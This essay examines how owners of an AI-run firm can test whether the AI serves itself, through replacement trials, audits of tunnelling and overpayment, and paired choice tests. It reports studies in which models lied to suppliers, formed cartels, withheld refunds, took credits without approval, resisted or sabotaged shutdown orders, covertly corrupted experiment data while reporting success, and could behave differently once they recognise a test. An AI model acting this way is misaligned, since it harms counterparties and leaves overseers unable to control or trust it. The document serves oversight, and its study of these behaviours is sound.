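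The owners should repeat the trial every year, with a new random selection of branches and little notice, so that the AI can't prepare a few well-documented ones for inspection. After the first trial, they can ask the AI to document whatever the fresh copy was missing. If the gap due to undocumented knowledge shrinks the next year, the AI has made itself easier to replace. If it grows, the owners should find out what new knowledge the AI has kept out of the records.

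When the owners test a replacement, they have to decide how much of the AI's history to give it. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) had one model take over another's work partway through a series of tasks, and found that a model given the record of its predecessor's sessions can also pick up its predecessor's behaviour. Weaker models generally did better with a stronger model's history than when they had done every session themselves, and a small model behaved more like the large one whose history it inherited. The evidence does not establish that the copied habits caused the better results. But a replacement with the AI's full history might copy its tendency to avoid paying dividends as well as its skill, so the owners should first test the replacement without the history, then add it in a later trial to see what changes.

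Even a short record can influence a successor. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a model taking over a conversation sometimes treated its predecessor's answers as settled instead of checking them against the source text. The effect depended on which model followed which, so a bad result with one replacement doesn't show that every replacement would fail. Switching between models of the same family made almost no difference, probably because they share conventions. A fresh copy of the AI might therefore understand an odd filing system that nobody else could, and the trial would count some of the firm's dependence on the AI as skill. Handing a few branches to a human team would help reveal this, though people may be slower and cost more.

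The length of the trial also matters, because most companies need weeks of engineering to change models. The first month or two would mainly measure the handover, so the owners should leave it out of the comparison. A replacement's profits also depend partly on decisions the previous manager made. *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment* (Casamatta and Guembel, 2004) shows that this can protect a poor manager even when a successor would be equally able, because the successor can blame bad results on what they inherited and so needs stronger financial incentives. An AI may not care about its reputation, but it would still be hard to tell which manager's decisions produced the results. For example, a replacement could raise its profits for a year by cutting maintenance, so the owners should inspect the branches at the end of the trial as well as add up their profits.

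The owners may not need to arrange every trial themselves. Developers retire their commercial models roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), so a firm that rents its AI will have to change models regularly. Each change tests the firm's documentation if the owners keep good figures from before and after. But all the branches would change at once, leaving no comparison group. The new model would also probably come from the same developer and might have the same aims.

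### What investors pay for control

Economists have also estimated what control of a company is worth from what buyers pay for it. When a buyer pays more than the market price for a controlling block of shares, the premium presumably reflects benefits that the other shareholders will not receive. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, studied 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries and found that control was worth 14% of a company's equity on average, with country averages from −4% to 65%.

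The working-paper version, *Private Benefits of Control* (2002), illustrates the calculation with an Israeli sale. In 1999 the Ofer brothers paid 508 shekels a share for 53% of Israel Corporation. The shares traded at 363 shekels after the announcement, so the brothers had paid 40% above the market price for 53% of the equity, and control was worth about 21% of the whole company (0.40 × 0.53).

A second method compares two classes of share in the same company that have similar rights to dividends but different voting rights. *The value of corporate voting rights and control* (Nenova, 2003) examined 661 such companies in 18 countries. The controlling votes were worth close to half of a company's market value in South Korea and almost nothing in Finland. Nenova regards these figures as lower bounds on what controlling shareholders take.

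The two methods can give very different results for the same country. In their working paper, Dyck and Zingales put the value of control at 2% in Australia and 65% in Brazil, while an earlier version of Nenova's paper put it at 23% in both. Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026), in *The Voting Premium*, argue that the usual measures often misstate what votes are worth, and that the voting premium can be negative. The averages may also be out of date, since Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found that the value of control had fallen significantly by 1999–2007.

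The results of these methods are also harder to interpret for an AI-run firm, because they measure what control is worth to whoever holds the votes. A small premium usually suggests that controlling shareholders can't take much for themselves. In the example firm, it could also mean that buyers think the votes don't bring control, because nobody could run the business without the AI. A replacement trial would help show which explanation is right.

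Investors' reaction to the sudden loss of a manager might be more informative. Shleifer and Vishny mention research showing that a company's share price can jump when an executive dies unexpectedly. They attribute the jump to the firm keeping many of the executive's contracts while no longer having to pay the executive. If a developer withdrew the example firm's model without warning and the shares rose, the rise would suggest that investors thought the AI was costing the owners more than its skill was worth. Other news about the firm could easily obscure the reaction, as it can with acquirer returns.

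### Expertise is hard to replace too

An AI that is very good at its job will also be hard to replace, and owners' most likely mistake with this evidence is to treat that difficulty as a sign that the AI is serving itself. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments building on a manager's strengths probably maximise value, even though they also entrench the manager. A steward that was unusually good at running trading networks ought to build some. Military Times reports that many Pentagon staff resisted losing Claude because they thought it was the best tool. Habit may partly explain that opinion, since Michael later told reporters that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT, although he had an interest in saying so.

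The two parts of the gap should therefore affect suspicion differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a large skill gap appears in 60% of self-serving AIs and 55% of those that serve their owners. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it raises a 5% suspicion only to 5.4%. Suppose also that the undocumented gap keeps growing after the owners ask for better records in 50% of self-serving AIs and 15% of those that serve their owners. Seeing that growth has a ratio of 3.3 and raises the same 5% suspicion to 15%. If the gap stops growing, suspicion falls to 3%. It doesn't fall further because a self-serving AI might keep excellent records to earn trust, or rely on some other protection, such as loan agreements that require immediate repayment if the management changes.

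Owners can limit their dependence on the AI without knowing its motives. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that head offices ration capital and demand unusually high returns from their divisions partly to stop managers from entrenching themselves. A higher required return would not have stopped the AI from choosing the trading network, which earned 20%. The owners could instead ask for a second valuation of each large project, which assumes a replacement runs it, and approve the project automatically only if that value also exceeds the cost. The warehouses would pass, since they cost $20m and would be worth $38m under a replacement, but the network would be worth only $10m and would fail. This rule would sometimes block a project that only a gifted and honest manager could run, so the owners might allow a few exceptions and cap the total they spend on them.

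## Tracing where profit comes from and where it goes

The owners of the example firm know that it earned $20m last year. They don't yet know how much of that came from misleading suppliers or overcharging customers, or how much more the firm would have earned if the AI had not overpaid parties it favours. Profit taken from suppliers or customers in these ways isn't value creation, even when the owners receive all of it. Overpayments are harder to spot because the money leaves the firm before anyone calculates the profit, so the owners can't get it by requesting a dividend.

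### How AI agents make money in a simulated market

Andon Labs' real shops have mostly lost money, so the best evidence on how an AI earns a profit comes from its simulations. *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row.

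The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. The instructions describe maximising profits and this balance as the agent's primary goal, and say that only the balance will count. An agent gains nothing in the score by being honest with suppliers or fair to customers.

Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because they went by human names. They could complain to the management, which sent the same automated reply each time and never intervened.

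Press reports have sometimes confused the single-player test with the competitive one, the Arena. Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in the single-player test, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) places that figure in the Arena. GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena with about $7,400, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, made about $3,200. Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its rivals in the Arena, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

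Opus 5 no longer holds the single-player record. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives newer results from September. The balances below come from the single-player test, and the conduct described comes from both tests.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
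| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes; proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Even the best of these falls far short of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could make in the year, an estimate by Andon Labs cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

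### Quotes, cartels and refunds

Asking a supplier for a lower price is ordinary bargaining, but several models supported the request with made-up numbers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it deliberately invented the number, which excludes ordinary mistakes.

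The models also tried to fix prices, then cheated one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50, then promptly sold it at $2.14. Opus 5 proposed that the rivals each stock different products. It rejected another price floor because the agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the US law against cartels, then offered a truce while planning to keep undercutting rivals on its most profitable product. TechFeed reports that it also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept this quiet for a week. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to collude, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

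Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and carry no clear penalty. The difference in refunds saved it about $108 a run, but it still finished about $400 behind Sol.

Claude Fable 5 came closer to accumulating control. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it planned to become a competitor's wholesaler and then dictate the competitor's prices, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship". Opus 5 also went into wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. In a real firm, this power over a rival wouldn't appear on the balance sheet, so an auditor would have to look for supply contracts that restrict what the buyer can charge.

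### Whether misconduct pays

Misconduct doesn't seem to be necessary for high profits. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance in the table and never lied. GPT-5.5 reportedly beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, although Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes this from a post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of GPT-5.5's developer. Andon Labs' own later tests support the description, since GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude in five Arena runs in June. Fable 5, the only model that proposed collusion in those runs, finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

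Opus 4.8 dropped the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models, apart from some price-fixing, and earned much less than Opus 4.7. Its lower earnings don't necessarily show that good conduct reduces profit, because it also sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, neither of which has anything to do with honesty. Its weakness in negotiation is harder to interpret, because Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and, Andon Labs found, got them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

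None of this is evidence of self-serving accumulation. Andon Labs told the agents to maximise the balance, so an agent that cheated a supplier was pursuing its assigned goal too hard, like the café manager that impersonated an employee. Some models also reasoned that the customers were only part of a simulation, and they might treat real customers better. The results give an owner good reason not to infer honest dealing from a high return. Dishonest dealing is also only weak evidence of disloyalty. If 50% of self-serving AIs would mislead suppliers, and so would 40% of AIs that serve their owners under pressure for profit, finding such a lie has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. It would raise a 5% probability that the AI is self-serving to only 6.2%.

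### How much of the profit is new value

The owners should still find out how much of the firm's profit depends on conduct like this. An AI that negotiates by email leaves a record of what it claimed, so an auditor can sample negotiations and compare each price the AI mentioned with the firm's invoices. The auditor can also compare complaints with refunds, and look for price rises that came after messages to competitors without any increase in costs.

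Suppose the auditor of the example firm concludes that last year the firm saved $3m by using invented quotes, withheld $1m in refunds it owed, and made $2m from an agreement with rivals. The remaining $14m of profit is a 14% return on $100m of capital, still above the 10% that the owners could get elsewhere. The firm therefore creates value, but considerably less than its accounts suggest.

The other $6m may not last. Suppliers who discover the false quotes will stop giving discounts, and US antitrust law lets injured customers sue for three times their losses, so the $2m from price-fixing could cost $6m. A 20% return that includes these gains is therefore worth less to the owners than one earned honestly.

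The auditor will have to decide which gains to deduct, because honest bargaining also moves money from a supplier to the firm. If the firm gets a discount by ordering in larger batches, the supplier's costs probably fall too and both sides gain. A discount won through tougher negotiation creates no new value, but few owners would object to it. A workable rule is to deduct only gains that depended on a falsehood, a broken obligation or an agreement between rivals.

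### Tunnelling

An AI that wanted resources for its own ends might also move them out of the firm. When people who control a company shift its value to parties they favour, economists call it tunnelling. The term comes from the Czech Republic, where controlling shareholders emptied newly privatised companies as if through a tunnel. Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer gave it a general meaning in *Tunneling* (2000). Their examples include outright theft, cheap asset sales, loan guarantees and contracts at prices that favour the controller.

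In one of their cases, the Peronnet family controlled a French company and set up a second one that the family alone owned. The second company bought land, built a warehouse on it and leased the warehouse to the first. Minority shareholders sued. The court decided that the expanding business had a legitimate use for a warehouse, and it did not examine whether the rent was fair. An owner auditing an AI's spending would make the same mistake by checking only whether purchases have a business purpose, because the firm can still overpay for things it needs.

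### Following a shock through a group of firms

Outsiders rarely see the prices in internal deals. In *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), Marianne Bertrand, Paras Mehta and Sendhil Mullainathan found a way to look for tunnelling without those prices. They studied Indian business groups, in which one family often controls many companies but owns a large share of some and a small share of others.

Suppose a family owns 20% of a steel company and 80% of a cement company. For each $1m it moves from the steel company to the cement company, the family loses $200,000 through its steel stake and gains $800,000 through its cement stake. It therefore has a reason to move money from steel to cement but not back.

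The economists first predicted each company's profit by multiplying its assets by the average return in its industry. A change in this prediction is a shock that the company's managers did not cause. They then estimated how far actual profits followed the predictions, in a regression that we can simplify to

profit = b × (own predicted profit) + c × (predicted profit of the rest of the group) + firm and year effects

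For an independent company, b should be close to one. Tunnelling would lower b for companies that lose money to the rest of the group and make c positive for companies that receive it.

Suppose a rise in steel prices should increase the steel company's profit by $10m. If it reports only $7m more, and the cement company reports an unexpected $3m, the money has probably moved from one to the other. But a boom in cement should leave the steel company's profit unchanged. This asymmetry matters because companies that were only insuring one another against bad years would share shocks in both directions.

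In data from 1989 to 1999, the economists found that group companies responded less to shocks in their own industries than independent companies did, and that they also responded to shocks that hit other members of their group. The money tended to flow towards companies in which the controlling family had a larger stake. Much of it moved through non-operating items, such as write-offs and one-off gains, so an auditor who checked only the prices of routine purchases could miss it.

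Jordan Siegel and Prithwiraj Choudhury challenged this interpretation in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (2012). The test assumes that, without tunnelling, companies in the same industry would react to a shock in the same way. Siegel and Choudhury argued that group companies in India compete differently from independent ones, and that this explained the results, not theft from minority shareholders. Money can also flow the other way. In *Propping and Tunneling* (2003), Eric Friedman, Johnson and Todd Mitton pointed out that controlling shareholders sometimes put their own money into a struggling company to keep it alive, since a failed company can't pay them anything later.

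### Whom an AI might favour

Unlike a family, an AI has no shareholdings to indicate where it would like the money to go, so the owners need another way to decide which deals to examine. The obvious candidates are deals with businesses run by the same model, with the model's developer, and with anyone who sells what an AI would need to pursue its own goals, particularly computing power, data and more copies of itself.

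The owners could start by requiring large suppliers and customers to state in their contracts which model sets their prices. Otherwise, two copies of the same model could agree on a price while the people on both sides believed they were dealing with an independent party.

They could then try a version of the shock test. Suppose the example firm receives an unexpected tax refund of $5m. If its spending on computing rises by $1.5m over the next few months while it handles the same number of orders, the owners should ask why. A surge in sales wouldn't work as the shock, because more orders need more computing. The test is only as reliable as the prediction of what an honest firm would have done, which is Siegel and Choudhury's objection on a smaller scale.

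A single firm also gets few windfalls, whereas Bertrand and her colleagues had data on many companies over a decade. A regulator might be better placed to run the test, since it could compare hundreds of firms that use the same model and check whether the same suppliers reliably did well in the firms' good years.

### An overpriced computing contract

For a single firm, comparing prices is likely to work better. Suppose the example firm buys its computing from a company run by a copy of its AI and pays $43.2m for what other suppliers would provide for $40m.

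| | At the market price | At the price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | $40m | $43.2m |
| Profit | $23.2m | $20m |
| Return on $100m of capital | 23.2% | 20% |
| Marginal q | 2.32 | 2.0 |
| Capital after ten years, all profit reinvested | $806m | $619m |

The example firm's 20% return is what remained after somebody had taken $3.2m. Marginal q is still twice the threshold. Richardson's residual, which flags firms that invest more than predicted, may even improve, because the firm has less money to invest. The firm could also meet every dividend request, because the requests would not include the missing money. If the overpayment grows with the firm, it costs the owners about $187m of capital by year ten.

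Outside bids would expose the overpayment, provided that somebody other than the AI asks for them. One contract would not be enough, because the price here is 8% above the market and honest bids for the same work can easily differ by more than that. If the markups on individual contracts have a standard deviation of 10%, the average over 25 contracts has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so an average markup of 8% would be hard to attribute to chance. The auditor should calculate the same average for suppliers that the AI has no reason to favour, because an AI that overpays everyone by 8% is just a poor negotiator.

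A firm can also pay a fair price for computing it doesn't need. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, which finished with only 7.5% more money. An AI that chose models for its own sub-agents could spend almost eight times as much and truthfully say that it had picked the best model. The owners should check how much the extra spending earned.

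Auditors should also match the computing bill to the firm's work. If they can use the usage logs to link $37m of a $40m bill to pricing, orders, forecasting and other known tasks, the AI should have to explain the other $3m. Every running copy of the AI should have a task, a start date and a person who can stop it. Auditors also need to know who else received the data the firm paid for, because the firm can hand over a copy and still have the original.

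Advance payments need a separate check, since they don't reduce profit when the firm makes them. Guohua Jiang, Charles Lee and Heng Yue described a similar problem in *Tunneling through Intercorporate Loans* (2010). Between 1996 and 2006, controlling shareholders took tens of billions of yuan from Chinese listed companies, largely through loans that the accounts recorded as "other receivables". The companies appeared to own an asset, but were often unlikely to get the money back. If the example firm's AI bought $30m of computing credits in advance from a supplier it favoured, the accounts would show $30m of credits where there had been $30m of cash. The owners should ask how soon the firm will use the credits and whether anyone else would buy them.

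### Whether models favour their own kind

An AI would have a motive to overpay a copy of itself only if it cared about the copy or expected something in return. Researchers have mostly studied a milder tendency of language models to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above those by other models or people, even where human judges thought the quality was equal. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the favouritism grew.

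Later experiments come closer to business decisions. In *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025), models chose between products from descriptions written by a person or by a language model. They chose the product with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated recruitment for 24 occupations and found that applicants whose CV the evaluating model had written were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

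Some of this preference is justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when a strong model was wrong, it still tended to favour its own answer.

These experiments concern text, and none of them shows that a model would knowingly pay a copy more than the market price. The AIs in the July Arena round broke their agreements too often to suggest solidarity among AIs in general, but the rivals there were different models. The more immediate risk for an owner is that an AI sincerely picks a copy's proposal because it thinks the proposal is better written. That would be a bias without a self-serving aim, but the owners would lose the same $3.2m.

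As an inexpensive precaution, someone can reduce every bid to a table of price, specification and delivery date, with no names, before the AI sees it. If the AI then stops choosing the copy's bids, it was probably responding to style. If it still pays extra after learning who the bidders are, the owners should ask what they get for the extra money. The extra spending may be justified, since two copies of one model might misunderstand each other less often and so save the firm time.

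### When nothing leaves the firm

A persistent markup that nobody can explain would be fairly strong evidence that a firm's AI serves itself. Suppose such markups appear in 20% of firms whose AI serves itself and 4% of firms whose AI serves the owners. Finding one would then raise a 5% probability that the AI serves itself to 21% (a likelihood ratio of 5). Finding none would lower it only to 4.2% (a ratio of 0.83).

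A clean result offers little reassurance because a self-serving AI may not need to send money anywhere. The Indian families moved profits between companies because they owned more of one than another. An AI that already controls a firm can use the assets where they are. The example firm could pay market prices to suppliers that have no connection with its AI, treat its customers fairly and reinvest every dollar at 20%. After ten years the AI would control $619m, and an auditor who traced every payment would find nothing wrong.

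## Offering choices that set the owners' interest against the firm's growth

If an AI sends no money out of the firm, its owners can still learn whom it serves by making it choose between their interest and the firm's growth. Ordinary investments rarely force this choice. The owners can force it by requesting a payout. They can also test whether the AI will give up control of a project or a division, and some of these tests cost almost nothing.

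### Four revealing decisions

Suppose the example firm's AI has $1m to spend on one of two delivery depots, each of which would earn $200,000 a year. The AI would run one depot itself, and an outside manager whom the owners can dismiss would run the other. An AI that cared only about its owners' profit would have no reason to prefer either depot, while one that wanted control would usually pick the depot it would run. The owners can learn little from a single choice, but they can offer many without reducing their return, because both depots earn the same.

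An offer for one of the firm's divisions is a harder test. Suppose the division earns $2m a year and has no room to grow, so it is worth $20m at a 10% cost of capital, and a buyer offers $25m. A steward would sell. The owners must decide beforehand that the $25m will go to them, because a self-serving AI would also sell if it could reinvest the money at 20% and earn $5m a year. They should also get their own valuation, since the AI could justify refusing by claiming that the rest of the firm depends on the division.

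A windfall tests what the AI does with money it hadn't planned for. Suppose the firm wins $30m in a lawsuit after funding every project that earns more than 10% that year. An AI acting for the owners would pay the money out to them, while a self-serving one would look for a reason to keep it. The owners can make such a reason harder to invent by asking the AI every quarter what it would do with more money. If it had no use for more in March, it should have to explain why it needs $30m in April.

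The owners can also order the AI to shrink the firm, for example by closing one of its 40 branches and paying out the proceeds from selling its assets. Each branch earns $500,000 a year, so a steward might well argue against the order, but would then carry it out. Somebody should check that the lease has ended and the branch's software has stopped running, because an AI could report a closure and keep part of the operation going under another name.

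### What eleven firms did with a windfall

In *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) studied how human managers responded to a test of this kind. They searched newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986 and found 110 companies that had won or lost awards in lawsuits. They wanted cases in which the money brought no new opportunities, so they excluded, for example, companies that still made the disputed product and those whose lawsuit had restrained an active competitor, which left 34. Removing companies with small awards, incomplete records or a defeat in court left 11. Several of these had sued AT&T over products they no longer made.

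The median award was 22% of the company's assets after tax and legal fees. The companies seemed to have few good uses for the money, since investors valued the median company at about half the book value of its assets. Loyal managers would probably have returned most of the money to investors.

| Use of the money | Median share of the award |
|---|---|
| Acquisitions | 101% |
| Share buybacks | 29% |
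| Extra pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Extra capital investment | 6% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |

These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 100%. Most of the companies also borrowed more after the award. The weakest companies bought businesses in fields new to them. DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit-collection business, and got rid of two of its three new businesses within two years.

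The buybacks are perhaps more revealing than the acquisitions, because managers generally bought shares from large outside shareholders, who could have challenged them, instead of offering to buy from all shareholders. Berkey Photo, for example, paid its largest shareholder more than the market price for a 16% stake. Three months earlier, that shareholder had been planning to raise its stake to 45%.

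Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the managers wanted their companies to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. By the economists' simplest measure, the median company was worth $31m less after three years than it would have been if its spending on research, investment and acquisitions had earned 10%. The main alternative explanation is that the managers were loyal but had been short of cash. Jamesbury fits this explanation best, because it started building a plant for new products and its market value rose by more than the award. It also paid out 56% of the award in dividends, although its managers and their families owned much of the stock. The economists acknowledge that 11 companies are too few for a definite conclusion.

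An AI with the same wish for independence could keep the $30m in listed shares instead of buying oil wells. The owners should look at where the AI puts a windfall as well as what the windfall earns. They should be particularly wary if the AI offers to buy out the owner who has asked the most questions.

Three companies in the study made no significant acquisitions after their awards, and all three merged with another company within three years. This complicates the view that a loyal manager should simply hold the cash. A manager who expects such a merger has a reason to spend the money, even on poor purchases. An AI might likewise prefer to hold assets that only it can run, rather than cash that the owners could easily take.

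### Twenty choices between equal projects

Windfalls are rare, but the owners could offer the choice between two depots 20 times. Suppose an AI that is indifferent to control picks the control-keeping option half the time, and a self-serving one picks it 80% of the time. If the AI picks it k times out of 20, the likelihood ratio is

(0.8 / 0.5)ᵏ × (0.2 / 0.5)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 1.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁰⁻ᵏ

With 16 such picks, the likelihood ratio is 1,845 × 0.0256, or about 47. An owner who initially put the chance that the AI is serving itself at 5% should now put it above 50%.

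| Control-keeping picks out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.06% |
| 12 | 0.18 | 1.0% |
| 14 | 2.9 | 13% |
| 16 | 47 | 71% |
| 18 | 756 | 98% |

Switching one pick to the other option changes the ratio by a factor of four, so a few choices can greatly change the result. An indifferent AI would still make 16 or more control-keeping picks in about one series out of 170. A regulator that tested 1,000 loyal AIs would wrongly suspect about six of them.

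The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, but an AI might settle on a policy for depots in the first choice and apply it to the next three. If the 20 choices were five decisions, each repeated four times, 16 control-keeping picks would count as four out of five. The ratio would then be 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or 2.6, and suspicion would rise only to 12%. The owners can reduce this problem by spreading the choices over different kinds of project and different months, and by offering some to separate copies of the AI that can't see one another's records.

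The options must also be equal in every respect a steward would care about, which is harder to arrange than equal returns. A prudent steward might prefer the depot it runs itself because it could change prices overnight, while an outside manager's contract might take months to renegotiate. It might also trust its own accounts more than somebody else's. If a cautious but loyal AI picked the control-keeping option 70% of the time, 16 such picks out of 20 would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 and would raise a 5% suspicion to 8%. If it picked that option 80% of the time, the test could not distinguish it from a self-serving AI.

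The owners can test whether prudence explains the AI's choice by removing the reason for caution. If the AI says that the manager's contract is too rigid, they can add a clause that lets the firm end it at a month's notice, then offer a similar choice again. They can also test how much return the AI will give up to keep control, by offering a choice in which the outside manager's depot earns 22% and the AI's still earns 20%. An AI that keeps choosing its own depot costs the owners $20,000 a year on each $1m, and it should be able to name a risk that justifies the loss. The owners should also shuffle the order of the options, in case the AI tends to pick the first one.

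### How AI systems have responded to such choices

Nobody has yet offered these choices to an AI running a profitable firm, but researchers have built smaller versions. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks in which a shortcut could help them succeed. In one task, a team was running out of cloud-computing credits, and the model could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could disable the controls that were about to shut down its machine. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

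Each task came in eight versions, which allowed the researchers to change one condition at a time. The four most relevant to an owner are:

| Version of the task | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |

The models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped, so they were probably not taking it out of habit. The owners could make the same comparison in the depot test by including some pairs in which the option that looks self-serving would give the AI no extra control. If the AI still favoured that option, it would have to be for some reason other than gaining control.

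Even so, the models mostly seemed to be trying to finish their work. A review of the runs confirmed 83 of the 86 shortcuts, and in 78 of those the model linked the shortcut to its assigned task. For example, when acting honestly left a team 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Taking the credits is misconduct, but it looks more like trying too hard to finish the task than self-serving accumulation. The results also show why independence matters, since three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the shortcuts.

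*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models seek power without being asked. Seven models completed a total of 2,800 computer-administration tasks in which they could give themselves extra access, hoard resources or hide what they had done. The corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from 0% to 5.6% across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it kept starting later tasks before receiving their instructions, which the researchers attribute to hallucination. Warning models that they would be terminated if they passed too few tests did not raise the overall rate.

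The models were much less willing to stop when told to. During some tasks, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert ordering it to abandon its work, along with a verification code from its original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60% to 70%. Claude reasoned that the alert was a trick because it came from the user, not the system. The researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation, so a valid order looked exactly like the kind of fraud a careful AI should resist.

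A well-known shutdown experiment has a similar weakness. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had models work through a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that they sometimes did so despite explicit instructions not to. But a model told to finish the problems and also to let itself be shut down before the end has conflicting instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that found ambiguous instructions could explain much of the resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

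Confusion can't easily explain every case, because some models have hidden what they did. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI laboratory whose project lead had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and it did so once. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't measure how often a model would do this in deployment. The model's objections also concerned the welfare of AI models, not money.

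Before ordering the AI to shrink the firm, the owners of the example firm should agree on the channel and the person the order will come from, state that it overrides the AI's other goals, and rehearse the procedure with a trivial order. A refusal would then have fewer innocent explanations. They should also ask specific questions afterwards and inspect the result, since the AI may report the order as "completed" without having done what they asked.

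If an AI resists a clear order that it knows is genuine, the owners have learned something important even if the AI isn't accumulating for itself. Suppose 30% of self-serving AIs would resist such an order, and 3% of AIs that serve their owners. Resistance would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise a 5% probability that the AI is self-serving to 34%. Compliance would have a ratio of 0.72 and lower that 5% only to 3.7%.

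### When the AI recognises a test

A clean result in the 20-choice calculation is strong evidence only if a self-serving AI would follow its preferences during the test. On that assumption, ten control-keeping picks out of 20 cut the estimated probability that the AI is self-serving from 5% to 0.06%, which appears to make a clean result even stronger evidence than a bad one. But a self-serving AI that noticed 20 suspiciously well-matched pairs of depots might start choosing at random. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

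Suppose a self-serving AI has a 50% chance of recognising the series and would then choose exactly as an indifferent one does. The likelihood ratio for 16 control-keeping picks falls from 47 to 24, which still raises suspicion to 56%. For 10 picks, the ratio rises from 0.012 to 0.51, so suspicion falls only to 2.6%. Offering another 100 choices would barely lower suspicion further, because the ratio can't fall below 0.5, the chance that the AI recognised the test. A bad result is stronger evidence than a good one because a self-serving AI that recognises the test has little reason to fail it.

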